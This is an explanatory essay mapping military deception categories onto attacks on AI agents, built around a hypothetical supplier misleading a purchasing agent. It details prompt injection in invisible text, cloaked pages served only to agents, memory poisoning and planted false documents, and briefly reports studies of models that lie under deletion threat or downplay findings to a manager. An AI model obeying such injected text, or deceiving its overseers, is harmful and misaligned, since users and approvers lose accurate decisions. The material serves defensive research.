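# Military deception categories applied to attacks on AI agents

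## What does it mean to deceive an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly reading observations, reasoning and acting through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a company's ordering system. Businesses use agents to write software, screen job applicants, answer mail and buy goods. Because an agent acts on what it reads, anyone who controls part of what it reads can influence what it does without breaking into the computer it runs on.

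Armies and intelligence services have long deceived human commanders similarly. Scholars of military deception categorize its methods chiefly by whether the deceiver hides something real or shows something false. Research on attacks against AI agents still lacks a common scheme. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, counted more than twenty public datasets of the most studied attack and found that they describe it in incompatible vocabularies, often based on how the attack arrives or what the attacker wants. The military categories sort attacks by the false picture the victim ends up with. Applying them to an AI agent takes some preparation, because it is not obvious what an agent perceives, what could count as a belief, or whom the attacker means to fool.

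### How an agent works

An AI agent might buy parts for a manufacturer. *Flowr* (2026) describes a supermarket supply chain system with a similar agent, which weighs suppliers by quality history, delivery reliability and price, then drafts purchase orders for a human to approve.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's typical cycle. The agent starts with the developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, and the user's task, such as finding a certified supplier of brackets and placing an order. Some agents then fetch background documents from a database. The model reasons in writing about what to do next and produces a tool call, a short structured request to open a page, look up a record or send a message. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, called the observation. The observation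 is added to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task is done.

A model can only read the text in its context window, which has a fixed size. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a year of running online shops and gives each model a window of 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Once the transcript reaches 120,000 tokens, the software around the model deletes the oldest exchanges, with a target of freeing 60,000 tokens. The agent must write anything it wants to keep into a separate memory, which holds at most 20 notes that it can read later. An agent that catches a supplier cheating in March will have no record of it in October unless it made a note.

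An agent's picture of its situation comes only from its instructions, the observations still in its context window, any notes it reads back, and general knowledge from training. A human buyer who doubts a supplier can call a colleague or drive past the factory, but an agent can make similar checks only if someone has given it the tools to do so.

### Where an outsider can reach it

Wang and colleagues grade these inputs by trust. They treat the system prompt and the user's request as trusted, and observations as untrusted because other people control the pages and files they come from. Background databases and training data fall in between. A conventional program takes different kinds of input through separate interfaces, but a language model gets a single run of text with markers between the parts. Nothing forces it to treat a sentence from a stranger's web page differently from one typed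 by its user.

In military deception, a conduit is a channel through which information reaches the target, and the purchasing agent has several. Suppliers write their own product pages and negotiation messages, and some may write their own reviews. Someone who controls a price-comparison tool can change the figures it returns. The agent's memory is a slower conduit, since a document it read last month may have left a false note there. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of this kind of poisoning, singles out fabricated attributes as especially worrying because they create constraints the user never set. For example, a planted note that the firm buys only from domestic suppliers would bias every later order.

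Some attacks change the agent itself rather than the information it receives. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits*, a survey by Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues (2025), covers one such attack, the backdoor, which is a hidden response that an attacker trains into the model. Planting a backdoor is closer to corrupting a commander than to deceiving one.

### A command, a false fact and a withheld fact

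To deceive is to cause a false belief in order to obtain an action, and both parts of that definition are necessary. NATO's doctrine on operations security and deception, *AJP-3.10.2* (2023), advises planners to use only as much deception as it takes to get the targeted decision maker to act, or refrain from acting, as desired. An out-of-date price list can mislead a purchasing agent, but this is deception only if someone left the list there for that purpose.

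The benchmark *DRNOISE* (2026) contains a task that suits the purchasing agent. The agent must find the one supplier whose safety certificate was still valid at the end of March 2024 and whose three deliveries that month all arrived on time. No single document gives the answer, so the agent has to combine a vendor directory with certificate expiry dates and arrival records. The correct supplier is Brindle Components. Suppose a rival, Orison Fabrication, wants the order anyway.

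Orison could add a line to its product page, in a part of the code that browsers do not display, telling any purchasing agent to select Orison whatever the other criteria. This is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly obeys text in the material it reads as an instruction. Whether obeying is wrong depends on what the user asked for, so no one can identify an injection from its wording alone. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing a sentence that asks the reader to send the completed report to a certain address. That sentence is content for the agent to report if the user wanted a summary, but a legitimate order if the user told the agent to carry out the document's instructions.

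Orison could instead supply a false fact. In *DRNOISE*, this is a short trade-press review that names Orison as the supplier that met both conditions. The review contains no instruction and looks like any other article. An agent that accepts it still does what its user asked and reasons soundly, but from a false premise.

Orison could also keep quiet. Suppose its certificate lapsed in February, and its website accurately lists prices, delivery times and customer names but gives no expiry date for the certificate. If the agent notices the gap and records the certificate as unconfirmed, Orison has withheld a fact without deceiving anyone, which soldiers call denial. If the agent assumes the certificate is still valid, it holds a false belief, and Orison has deceived it if Orison was counting on that assumption. NATO's doctrine makes a similar distinction. It covers protecting one's own information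 under operations security and gives deception a separate chapter, though it also lists better operations security among the things deception can achieve.

Real frauds mix these forms. Of the 576 suppliers in *E-Commerce Bench*, 152 are fraudulent. Some cheat during the negotiation by inventing membership fees, promising discounts that never arrive, or faking urgency. Others quote prices in the same range as honest firms, then ship only 60% to 70% of the goods, or ship defective ones. This second group deceives mostly by omission, although taking payment for a hundred units implies a promise to send a hundred. The concealment continues after the sale, because returns of defective goods are counted in one return rate for the product's whole stock, which doesn't identify the supplier responsible.

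A planted command often deceives the agent that obeys it, even if the agent believes nothing false about Orison, because the agent is wrong about who is speaking. Wang and colleagues trace the weakness to untrusted text that can imitate trusted text, and an injection written to look like a message from the developer is a forgery in the ordinary sense. A bare command that the model follows simply because it is a command fits the definition of deception poorly, since it doesn't rely on a false belief.

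Experimenters can test the forms separately. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which agents order meals for customers, dishonest restaurants use fake awards in one condition, fabricated reviews in another and injected instructions in a third. The strongest injection combines the forms, since it poses as an emergency system message and falsely reports that health inspectors have closed a competitor. The forms also call for different defenses. An agent that never took orders from web pages would be safe from the hidden line on Orison's site but just as exposed to the trade review. The agent would have to notice that the expiry date was missing, because there is no suspect text to find.

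### What it means for an agent to believe something

In these experiments, an agent believes something if it reasons and acts as if it were true. This definition covers only behaviour, not consciousness. "Belief" is a useful word for an agent that reads a review, cites it in its written reasoning, drops Brindle from its shortlist and drafts an order to Orison, though not for something as simple as a thermostat.

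*DRNOISE* measures this with 100 tasks, each in a clean and a noisy version. Both versions have the same question, background documents and true records, but the noisy one adds a document that asserts a particular wrong answer. Conditional deference is the share of tasks solved in the clean version for which the agent gives the planted answer in the noisy version. Since the agent has shown that it can do these tasks, and its error matches the planted value exactly, the false document is by far the most likely cause. Conditional deference ranged from 61% to 98% across five models. In some of these runs, the agent stopped searching before it found the records that refute the claim. In others, it had the decisive record in its context and still gave the false answer. Both cases count as belief in the working sense.

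Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a looser measure in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*. Their drift rate is the proportion of wrong verdicts among the cases in which the agent gives a verdict. It sensibly leaves out cases in which the agent declines to answer, but it treats every wrong verdict as deception, including those the agent would have reached without an attack. Their agents erred in 5% to 15% of cases when there was no attack.

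Beliefs in this sense can last. The attack in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) adds a statement to an agent's stored profile that its counterpart is not human, and the agent keeps relying on it even when later messages mention real humans.

Judging belief by action is still difficult because an agent that obeys Orison's hidden line and an agent that trusts the trade review place the same order. A test that records only that order cannot distinguish them. A tester could do so by asking each agent to list every supplier with a current certificate. The agent that trusted the review should include Orison, while the agent that only followed a command to buy has no reason to.

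### Who does the deceiving, and who is deceived

The military categories apply when an outsider creates a falsehood and the agent, its user or its monitor accepts it. Much of the research on "AI deception" instead concerns models that deceive. In an example from *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a model has information that a major supplier uses forced labour, but its report to the supply-chain manager reduces the finding to "allegations" in a list of lesser problems. *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (2025) covers models that lie under threat of deletion.

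Any of those three can be the deception target, meaning the decision maker whose action the deceiver wants to change. If the purchasing agent can spend money alone, the agent is the target. If a manager approves each order, as in *Flowr*, Orison needs the manager's approval, so the manager is the target and the agent only passes on a false recommendation. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this second case agent-mediated deception. In the study, 303 people worked with compromised agents in nine realistic settings, including one where a hidden note in a résumé skewed a hiring recommendation, and only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack. Li and colleagues suggest that people are wary of an unsolicited email, but when they have delegated a task to an agent themselves, they mostly want to know if it has finished. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six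 traps*, researchers at Google DeepMind likewise put attacks on the human behind the agent in a separate class. These attacks work through misleading summaries and the fatigue of approving one request after another.

The third possible target is the monitor, a person or program that watches the agent and can step in. A monitor often sees something different from what the agent sees. Chang and colleagues point out that a reviewer who checks a web page in a browser will miss text in the page's code that the agent receives, and that an agent may be able to decode a message that a small detection program cannot. Orison's hidden line is meant to make the agent follow it without anyone who checks the page noticing it.

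### How researchers test agents

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it on behalf of its owner or an evaluator. The attackers may run a fixed set of attacks automatically or work by hand on live systems. Shapira, Bau and colleagues worked by hand in *Agents of Chaos*, on agents that had email accounts, files and lasting memory.

Researchers usually measure these attacks by their success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, six models followed injected instructions on 25% of tasks on average. The rate can mislead because it covers only the attacks someone thought to include, and Chang and colleagues warn that thousands of cases may test only a handful of distinct properties. It can also make an incapable agent look resistant. When Zhan and colleagues laid a trail of fake research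 papers that led agents in circles, the older model Llama-3-70B entered the trap in under 6% of runs. But it used its tools properly in only eight runs, and in seven of those it entered the trap.

Defenders sometimes use deception too. A honeypot is a fake system or file meant to attract, delay or expose an intruder, which may now be an AI agent. *AgentLSD* (2026) adds such traps to hacking exercises for security agents and runs each exercise with and without them, much as *DRNOISE* does with its false documents.

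A staged environment goes further, because a single deceiver arranges most or all of what the agent can observe. Zhan and colleagues built a test system, Potemkin, that makes this possible. It intercepts every result the agent's tools return and can alter it before passing it on. Evaluators also stage environments for ordinary tests. In *E-Commerce Bench*, for example, every supplier, customer and news item is simulated. In the purchasing agent's case, a single false review left the certificate records intact, so a more careful agent could have found Brindle. If Orison also controlled the vendor directory, the expiry dates and the delivery logs, more careful checking would only turn up more evidence for Orison.

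## How do armies and intelligence services classify deception?

Two American researchers, J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley, published the best-known classification in 1982. They divided deception into hiding the real (dissimulation) and showing the false (simulation). In their scheme, a deceiver can hide a real thing by masking, repackaging or dazzling, and can show a false one by mimicking, inventing or decoying.

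Orison Fabrication could use any of the six categories of deception on the purchasing agent. Brindle Components deserves the order and Orison's safety certificate lapsed in February, but Orison wants the agent to believe otherwise. Each trick has a precedent in war or espionage. Writers who describe these precedents rarely name a category, so the matches between precedents and categories are based on the definitions.

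### Three ways of hiding

Masking makes the real thing invisible to the target. *The Agentic AI Army That Never Was* (Pappa and Williams) retells a case from the 1970s that Whaley collected. The CIA was photographing the Soviet Union with the KH-11 satellite, and the Soviets often moved or hid missile equipment to keep it out of the pictures. After a redesign, the satellite sent its pictures to a second satellite, which relayed them to the ground. The Soviets could no longer detect a transmission, so they assumed the satellite had stopped working and no longer hid their missiles. The CIA kept taking pictures, and the Soviets learned of the change only from an informant.

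Orison could mask its lapsed certificate by announcing the lapse only inside a scanned image. A person visiting the site could read the notice, but an agent that receives only the page's text would miss it, find last year's certificate and mark Orison as certified.

Repackaging disguises the real thing as something else. Caddell (2004), in *Deception 101*, a primer for the US Army War College, recalls that President Eisenhower tried to pass off U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union as NASA weather research. The government acknowledged the flights but lied about their purpose. The cover story failed after the Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960 and put the pilot on trial. Orison might announce its lapse as a "migration to the new certification scheme". The agent would read the whole notice but treat it as routine paperwork.

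Dazzling leaves the real thing within reach but confuses the target too much to pick it out. Caddell describes the Japanese ambassadors who kept negotiating in Washington before the attack on Pearl Harbor as a source of "noise". Their talks forced the Americans to consider several possible Japanese intentions, which made it harder to conclude that war was coming. (The talks could also be seen as a disguise for war preparations, which would make them repackaging.) Orison is a clearer example. It publishes certificates for every plant, product line and subsidiary, in several revisions with overlapping dates, and includes the lapsed one among them. If the software around the agent deletes old text to make room, as in *E-Commerce Bench*, the first certificates may be gone by the time the agent opens the last.

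### Three ways of showing

Mimicking imitates something real that the target already trusts. In the Second World War, the British used radar emulation equipment in an operation called Moonshine, and German operators misjudged how many aircraft were approaching. Pappa and Williams report that the Germans discovered the trick and adjusted. About a year later the British used the same equipment again, and it worked. Orison could copy the name and layout of the certifying body's public register and host a page that lists its own certificate as still valid.

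Inventing is making up something that does not exist. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies set out dummy tanks, aircraft and landing vessels and sent false radio messages for military units that Caddell notes were entirely imaginary. The trade-press review that names Orison as the only qualified supplier is also an invention, since no journalist ever compared the firms. If Orison printed the review under the name of a real magazine, Orison would also be mimicking.

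Decoying draws the target's attention or effort to a false object. doc.surf's *Military Deception*, an online encyclopedia article, gives the example of Operation Hydra, a British air raid on Peenemünde. Eight Mosquito aircraft flew towards Berlin. The Germans mistook them for the start of another attack on the city, and most German fighters went there instead of to Peenemünde. Orison could set up a third supplier with very low prices and puzzling records. An agent with a limited number of searches might use most of them on this supplier and have few left to check Orison's certificate.

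The bargain supplier is also an invention, so inventing and decoying are easy to confuse. Pappa and Williams treat inventing as static and decoying as more responsive to what the target does. A simpler test is what the deceiver needs from the false object. Orison needs the agent to believe the trade review, but it only needs the agent to spend time on the bargain supplier, even if the agent sees through it.

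Bell thought masking and mimicking worked best. Whaley agreed, and rated dazzling and decoying lowest because they usually produce "a mere razzle dazzle effect". Pappa and Dirie's *Unlikely Bedfellows?* takes these opinions from one of Whaley's unpublished manuscripts. Both men based their judgements on historical cases with human targets, but an AI agent that reads everything in order might be much easier to overwhelm than a general with a staff.

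### Why every deception does both

Whaley explained the connection between hiding and showing with the example of a bag of gold coins. If he buries the coins in his backyard, he hides his wealth, but he also shows something false, because his house now looks like the home of a man without gold. Orison's scanned image likewise hides the lapse and, by doing so, shows a supplier with its papers in order.

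The U.S. Naval Institute's *Are We Deceiving Anyone* (1989) recommends that planners first decide what the enemy should perceive. They then study the real operation's pattern and mask, repackage or dazzle whatever would give it away. Finally, they build the false plan's pattern by mimicking, inventing or decoying. A planner who only hides the real operation leaves a gap that the enemy may wonder about.

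A deceiver can also combine the two halves. Caddell advises an army with a dummy tank to camouflage it, since nobody leaves a real tank in the open. The camouflage must look like a real attempt to hide the tank but still let the enemy spot it. Orison could similarly leave its copied register two or three links deep for a diligent agent to find.

Showing the false doesn't always require a false statement. Caddell separates fabrication, which creates untrue information, from manipulation, which presents true information in a misleading way. In the 1970s, some carmakers responded to worries about fuel by advertising how far their inefficient cars could travel on a full tank, without mentioning that the tanks were much bigger. Similarly, if Orison made only two deliveries in a year, both on time, it could truthfully advertise a year without a late delivery. Checking each sentence separately for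 accuracy would not catch this kind of deception.

### How American planners build a deception

Bell and Whaley's categories describe individual tricks. For a whole operation, American officers use the method in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.4*. Its newest public edition dates from 2017 and replaced *Military Deception* (2012). The Joint Chiefs' March 2025 chart, *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, still lists the publication but gives no edition dates. There may be a later revision that isn't public, since only holders of a military access card can see the full list of publications, according to the Joint Chiefs' *Joint Doctrine Home*.

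Planners first decide what they want the adversary to do. The target is whoever has the authority and means to do it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that the enemy's collection system is normally a conduit, not the target. They define a filter as any point in a conduit where someone or something combines, condenses or slants the information. An agent that reads forty supplier pages and sends its manager one paragraph is a filter. If the manager makes the decision, Orison has to plan for what the agent will include in that paragraph.

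The deception story is the false account that the deceiver wants the target to piece together and act on. The Joint Chiefs recommend writing it to read like the enemy's own intelligence estimate. For the purchasing agent, that would be the note it might write to justify the order, saying that Orison has been continuously certified, has delivered on time, and is the only supplier that meets both conditions. A story has to pass four tests.

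- **Believable.** The account has to fit what the target already expects. An agent that has read thousands of ordinary supplier pages will find an ordinary one easy to accept.
- **Verifiable.** A target that checks has to find support. If the agent looks up the certificate after reading the trade review, the copied register should be there.
- **Consistent.** The pieces have to agree. A review that praises a March delivery and a log that shows none would spoil each other.
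- **Executable.** The deceiver must be able to carry the plan out. Orison can write its own pages but may have no way into the buyer's arrival records.

The U.S. Naval Institute's 1989 essay has a nearly identical list, with "simple" in place of the Joint Chiefs' "executable". The Joint Chiefs add that most of what the target sees should be true. The deception would therefore rely heavily on Orison's real address, prices and customers.

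The Federation of American Scientists' *Competing Observables* defines a competing observable as anything the target can see that contradicts or weakens the story. Brindle's valid certificate is one, and so is the true entry for Orison in the real register. The Joint Chiefs offer planners four responses, and Orison could try them all. It could hide the entry, or work it into the story by claiming that the register is slow to update. It could knock out the conduit, perhaps by overloading the register's website. Or it could accept the risk that the agent will look, which may be reasonable because some agents in *DRNOISE* had the decisive record in front of them and still gave the planted answer.

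Planners check their work with three questions, which they abbreviate to "see, think, do": did the target see the deceptive event, did the target conclude that it was genuine, and what did the target then do? A deception has failed if the commander it targets believes it but doesn't change any orders.

These questions would improve many experiments on agents. A success rate usually records only the last step, so it doesn't show why an attack failed. The agent may never have opened the false page, may have read it and rejected it, or may have believed it but lacked permission to place the order. Only a rejection is evidence that the agent can recognise a deception.

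The Joint Chiefs also name four techniques. A feint is a real attack that makes contact with the enemy and misleads them about the time or place of the main attack. Doc.surf's example is the German attack on the Netherlands and Belgium in May 1940, made while another army group entered France through the Ardennes. A demonstration is a show of force without contact. A ruse deliberately exposes false or confusing information for the enemy to collect. A display simulates or disguises units and equipment. The "Ghost Army" of the Second World War specialised in displays, and *After a Decade, the Marine Corps Releases New Deception Doctrine* (2024) mentions its inflatable vehicles and fake radio traffic.

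Ruses and displays both consist of information that someone arranges for a target to find, so they can be used in web pages and databases with little change. A feint against an agent could be a crude prompt injection that the buyer's filter is sure to catch, sent so that the people watching the filter overlook a subtler false record. A demonstration depends on the threat of force and has no obvious equivalent in a purchasing decision.

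The doctrine also includes the terms "dazzling" and "repackaging", with slightly different meanings from Bell and Whaley's. The Joint Chiefs define dazzling as overloading enemy sensors with many false indicators, so it involves a good deal of showing. Orison's pile of genuine certificates would fit Bell and Whaley's definition but not the Joint Chiefs'.

Another tactic is conditioning, in which the deceiver repeats a harmless action until the target stops paying attention. Caddell notes that the attackers in both the Yom Kippur War of 1973 and the Falklands War of 1982 began under cover of training exercises that resembled earlier, harmless ones. A supplier could condition a purchasing agent by filling a dozen small orders honestly before cheating on a large one, but only if the agent keeps notes on the earlier orders.

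### Doubt and false certainty

Deceptions can also be classified by their effect on the target's state of mind. Caddell traces this division to Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig, who in 1982 separated deceptions that increase ambiguity from those that lead the target towards one particular wrong conclusion. The Joint Chiefs call the second kind ambiguity-decreasing, because it leaves the enemy "very certain and very wrong".

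Operation Bodyguard, which protected the Normandy landings, used both kinds of deception. The Allies threatened Norway and the Balkans to make the Germans spread their attention. They also worked to convince the Germans that the landing in France would come at the Pas-de-Calais. According to Caddell, this second effort succeeded so well that many German commanders took the Normandy landings for a diversion.

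Deception that creates doubt and deception that creates false certainty suit different opponents. The Federation of American Scientists' *Military Deception* quotes a 2019 US Army manual that recommends creating doubt in an indecisive commander who avoids risk, because that commander will delay until it is too late. The manual recommends creating false certainty in a strong-minded commander who accepts risk, by building on what that commander already believes.

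Developers partly choose which of these an agent resembles. If the purchasing agent must ask its manager whenever records conflict, Orison could make it stop and wait by planting three different expiry dates for Brindle's certificate. The delay helps Orison if Brindle's offer expires on Friday. An agent told to finish without asking is a better target for the trade review, which gives it a definite answer and a reason to stop searching.

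This division cuts across the six categories. Dazzling mostly raises doubt, and mimicking usually creates certainty, but a copied register that contradicts the real one could leave the agent unable to tell which to trust. Both the method and its effect on the target are worth recording, because a test that counts only wrong purchases will miss an attack meant to prevent any purchase.

### Denial and the double agent

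Whaley's coin example shows that denial and deception are hard to separate. Successful concealment always leaves the target with some picture of the situation, and that picture may be wrong. The Joint Chiefs treat camouflage and concealment as operations security and associate decoys with deception. Bell and Whaley would count much of that camouflage as masking, which is a form of deception in their scheme.

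Even the Joint Chiefs have a borderline category, "deception in support of operations security". It targets only foreign intelligence services and does not aim at any specific action, the "do" that the Joint Chiefs otherwise insist on. Orison's scanned notice goes beyond denial, because Orison counts on the agent to assume that the old certificate is still valid.

Intelligence services contributed the double agent, who appears to spy for one side while working under the control of the other. The target receives false reports from a source it regards as its own. John Masterman, who chaired the British committee that supervised double agents in the Second World War, described the practice in *The Double-Cross System* (1972). One of these agents, Juan Pujol, code-named Garbo, told his German handlers three days after the Normandy landings that the landings were a diversion and the main attack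 would come at Calais. The Germans listened because Garbo had spent years sending them reports, many of them true.

The equivalent for a purchasing agent would be a certificate-checking service that the agent's owner pays for and Orison secretly controls. The service gives correct answers about hundreds of companies and a wrong one about Orison. An auditor who samples its answers would probably rate it highly. In Bell and Whaley's terms, Orison is mimicking an independent checker.

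Masterman claimed that the British controlled the whole German espionage system in Britain. Germans who checked one spy's report against another's would therefore have been comparing two reports from the same deceivers. This control over every source is the closest wartime precedent for a staged environment.

### How a target finds things out

Bell later co-wrote *Deception for Computer Security Defense* (Yuill, Feer and colleagues, 2004), which argued that defenders could deceive hackers because hackers depend so heavily on network data. In *Using Deception to Hide Things from Hackers* (2006), Jim Yuill, Dorothy Denning and Fred Feer describe hiding from the target's side, listing three ways the target can discover a hidden thing. The deceiver has to defeat each one available to the target.

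The first is direct observation, which requires the target to sense the thing and recognise it. Masking stops the target from sensing it, for example when the lapse notice is in an image the agent can't read. Repackaging lets the target sense it but not recognise it, for example when the agent reads about a "migration" and doesn't realise that this means a lapse.

A target can also investigate by collecting evidence and forming a hypothesis. The agent does this when it combines the vendor directory, the expiry dates and the arrival records. Orison can remove a piece of the evidence, bury it, or supply a hypothesis that makes further investigation seem unnecessary.

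Finally, the target can learn from other people or agents. Orison might be unable to hide its lapse from a former customer. If that customer posts an angry review, Orison would have to discredit the customer or drown out the review.

The model is harder to apply to a language model. A soldier with binoculars sees a tank, or something that looks like one, whereas a purchasing agent never sees a bracket or a delivery truck, only text that a person or program wrote. Nearly everything it observes is therefore also something it has learned from others, so it has fewer independent ways to find out what is true. A camera or direct access to a warehouse scale would give it another way to check, unless someone tampered with the feed.

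### Choosing one category for a mixed trick

If every deception both hides and shows something, classifying it as one or the other requires a rule. Yuill, Denning and Feer classify by the deceiver's primary intent, and the same rule works for attacks on agents. Camouflage over a dummy tank conceals something, but the army wants the enemy to see a tank, so the deception counts as showing. Caddell reports a similar practice among American officers, who label a deception strategic, operational or tactical according to its objective, so the same dummy tank can belong to any of the three levels.

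Intent can be hard to read, because Orison wants both to conceal the lapse and to appear certified. It helps to ask whether the deception would still work if the target never noticed the deceiver's work. The copied register would be useless if it went unnoticed, so it is a case of showing. The scanned image works best when the agent passes over it, so it is a case of hiding. Researchers who build an attack usually state its aim, which settles most experimental cases. When someone discovers an attack on a live website, they have to infer the intent from how the attack is built.

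The category also depends on the target. Orison's hidden command to the agent counts as masking for a monitor who views the page in a browser. If the command poses as a message from the developer, it counts as mimicking for the agent.

### Earlier uses of the categories for AI

People applied the military categories beyond the battlefield well before AI agents existed. *Deception for the Cyber Defender* maps battlefield techniques onto computer defence, and its targets include the attackers' code as well as the attackers. EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project, has applied masking, repackaging and dazzling to propaganda. One of its examples of masking is a report that former German chancellor Gerhard Schröder called Russia's annexation of Crimea legitimate, with no mention of his posts at Russian state-controlled energy companies. Another is a claim by Belarus's leader that Western armies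 stood at the border, which drew attention away from protests. That claim is a decoy by the definitions above, so careful people can evidently classify the same trick differently.

Armed forces have begun to treat an opponent's AI as something to mislead. Defense One (2025) reports that Chinese companies sell tools that build test cases to fool AI models, and argues that these defensive products also teach the skills needed to attack an opponent's algorithms. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* discusses perfidy, the legal category for abuse of the enemy's trust in protected signs such as the red cross. It argues that an AI system has in effect relied on such a sign if it classifies an object as protected and therefore holds back an attack. This kind of reliance resembles the working definition of belief for agents.

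Three position papers from 2026 come closest to applying Bell and Whaley's scheme to AI agents. Tim Pappa, a specialist in deceiving hackers, is first author of all three. In *HoneyContent*, Pappa and Roberts (2026) propose surrounding fake files with a plausible story about their owner, to convince human and AI intruders that the files are real. Their support for the claim about AI intruders comes from experiments by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, who misdirected attacking agents by suggesting that a task was already complete. Pappa and Williams go further and suggest that a company could invent a large force of AI defenders, since rumours of them might deter or mislead intruders more than real agents would.

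In the third paper, *Deceptive Misuse of Low-Code Platforms*, the targets are human. Pappa and Sane imagine an intruder, human or AI, who dazzles a company's security staff by using the company's own automation software to send hundreds of explicit emails. They discussed the scenario with security practitioners, who thought aloud about how they would respond. The practitioners weren't told what kind of intruder it was, and none seems to have pictured an AI. None of the three papers includes a controlled test on a language model, so they offer arguments and practical experience but don't measure which category works on an agent. They also use terms inconsistently. Pappa and Sane describe dazzling as a way to attract an opponent's attention and misdirect it, which is close to what Bell and Whaley meant by decoying.

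Most other work classifies deception by AI systems. *AI Deception* (2025) uses the word "feint" for a tactic of AlphaStar, a program that played the strategy game StarCraft II and displayed false troop positions while preparing its real attack elsewhere. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) uses no military categories and sorts deceptive outputs by goal, object and mechanism. It applied this scheme to 50 benchmarks and found that most tested fabrication and few tested omission. If tests of deceived agents have the same imbalance, hiding has received too little attention there as well.

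In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) make the most thorough use of the six categories. They built a version of the party game Among Us in which two "imposters" secretly try to eliminate six "crewmates". AI agents that could see the game world played both roles. From 48 game logs, two of the researchers listed 23 deceptive behaviours and assigned each to one of Whaley's categories. Eight count as inventing, four each as masking and decoying, three as repackaging, and two each as mimicking and dazzling. All eight inventions are spoken lies, such as a false alibi, while all the masking is physical, such as killing only when nobody is watching.

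Some of these labels are debatable. The paper describes an imposter who pretends to work on a crewmate's task as one that "mimics ordinary crewmate behavior", yet labels this repackaging rather than mimicking. It
 also labels failing to report a body as decoying, although this mainly conceals. Two human annotators agreed well on which behaviours occurred (Cohen's kappa was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but this doesn't show that a second team would have chosen the same Whaley label for each behaviour.

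Ahn and colleagues studied how agents deceive, but the crewmates in their game were agents too, so the results also bear on how agents are deceived. The clearest difference between models that won as imposters and those that lost was how well they blended in with the crewmates, though some of the top models relied more on spoken lies. A win is only indirect evidence that the crewmates believed something false, because an imposter can also win by killing crewmates who never formed any opinion about it.

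No published work appears to sort the known attacks on what AI agents perceive and how they reason into all six categories. Placing an attack in one of them therefore requires a new judgement, and the disagreements over Lukashenko's claim and the unreported body suggest that some of these judgements will be disputable.

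## Which known attacks on agents work by hiding something?

Attackers often hide different things from different parties, such as the agent and the person who checks its work, so some attacks fit two labels. Reports of these attacks don't use Bell and Whaley's terms, so the labels are interpretations.

### Text that people cannot see

Many agents read a page's code, or text extracted from it, so they also receive words that people can't see because they are white on a white background, shrunk to a single pixel or placed beyond the edge of the screen.

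*Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) describes an 11-day trial on a personal website in April. Each page carried one of three injections in white text one pixel high. Each injection was a request for any visiting agent to open a certain address and supply a code for the injection and the agent's own name. Outsiders made 48 requests. Eleven included the code, but none also included the agent's name. OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, sent the code but left the name blank or returned the placeholder.

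The write-up treats this as partial obedience, but a program that copied the link without understanding the sentence around it might have done much the same. The trial is good evidence that invisible text reaches AI companies' crawlers, but weak evidence that the crawlers follow instructions in it. The trial ended early because somebody noticed the injections and reported them to the hosting provider.

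Criminals also hide instructions in web pages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns documented by the security company Zscaler. In both, the attackers pushed their sites up the search rankings and hid instructions from human visitors by placing them off-screen or in metadata that machines read. One site posed as the documentation for a software library to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, reported its first sighting of hidden instructions meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer.

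When Orison's page hides an instruction to the agent, the masking deceives the manager who approves the purchase. The manager opens the page, sees an ordinary product description and wrongly concludes that the agent chose Orison on its merits. The agent obeyed the hidden instruction and may not believe anything false.

The share of agents that obey hidden text measures the strength of the command. To measure how well the masking works, a tester would have to compare how often the people and programs checking the agent's sources catch the same instruction when it is visible and when it is invisible. *Prompt Injection Experiment* had no visible version for comparison.

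It also matters whether anyone would have looked. If the purchasing agent can spend money alone and nobody ever opens Orison's page, hiding the line changes no one's decision. The line is then a command, hidden only as a precaution. In the advertisement case, the AI reviewer follows the command, and the platform's staff falsely believe that the advertisement passed a genuine review.

### Pages that only agents receive

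A scanner can find invisible text because the text is still part of the page that everyone receives. JFrog's *New Invisible Attack Creates Parallel Poisoned Web Only for AI Agents* points out that a server can avoid detection by sending agents a separate page. A scan of the human version then finds nothing, and the agent can't detect the switch because it receives only one version of the page.

*A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes a server that first checks each visitor for signs of automation, such as traces of the software that controls the browser, an identification string that the agent's maker has published, or a network address in a data centre. The server then sends agents an altered page and everyone else the harmless one. Dishonest websites have long used this technique, known as cloaking, to show search engines different content from what visitors see.

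Zychlinski tested the attack with a site that showed people documentation for programmers but showed agents a page requiring them to authenticate with a secret key stored on the user's machine. The attack worked on the coding tool Cursor with each of the three models tried, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This was a very small test on models that are now old, and the page gave the agents a false reason to hand over the key rather than a bare command. The attack used mimicking to make the theft look like a login to the agents, and masking to hide it from the user.

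Websites can distinguish AI agents from human visitors. In *FP-Agent*, Wang (2026) recorded people and seven browsing agents as they booked flights, shopped and used a forum. The agents typed, scrolled and moved the mouse differently from the people and from one another. A detector based on these differences recognised all seven agents, while the bot detection of Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, recognised one. Wang aimed to help websites control agent traffic, but a hostile site could use the same signals to choose which visitors to attack.

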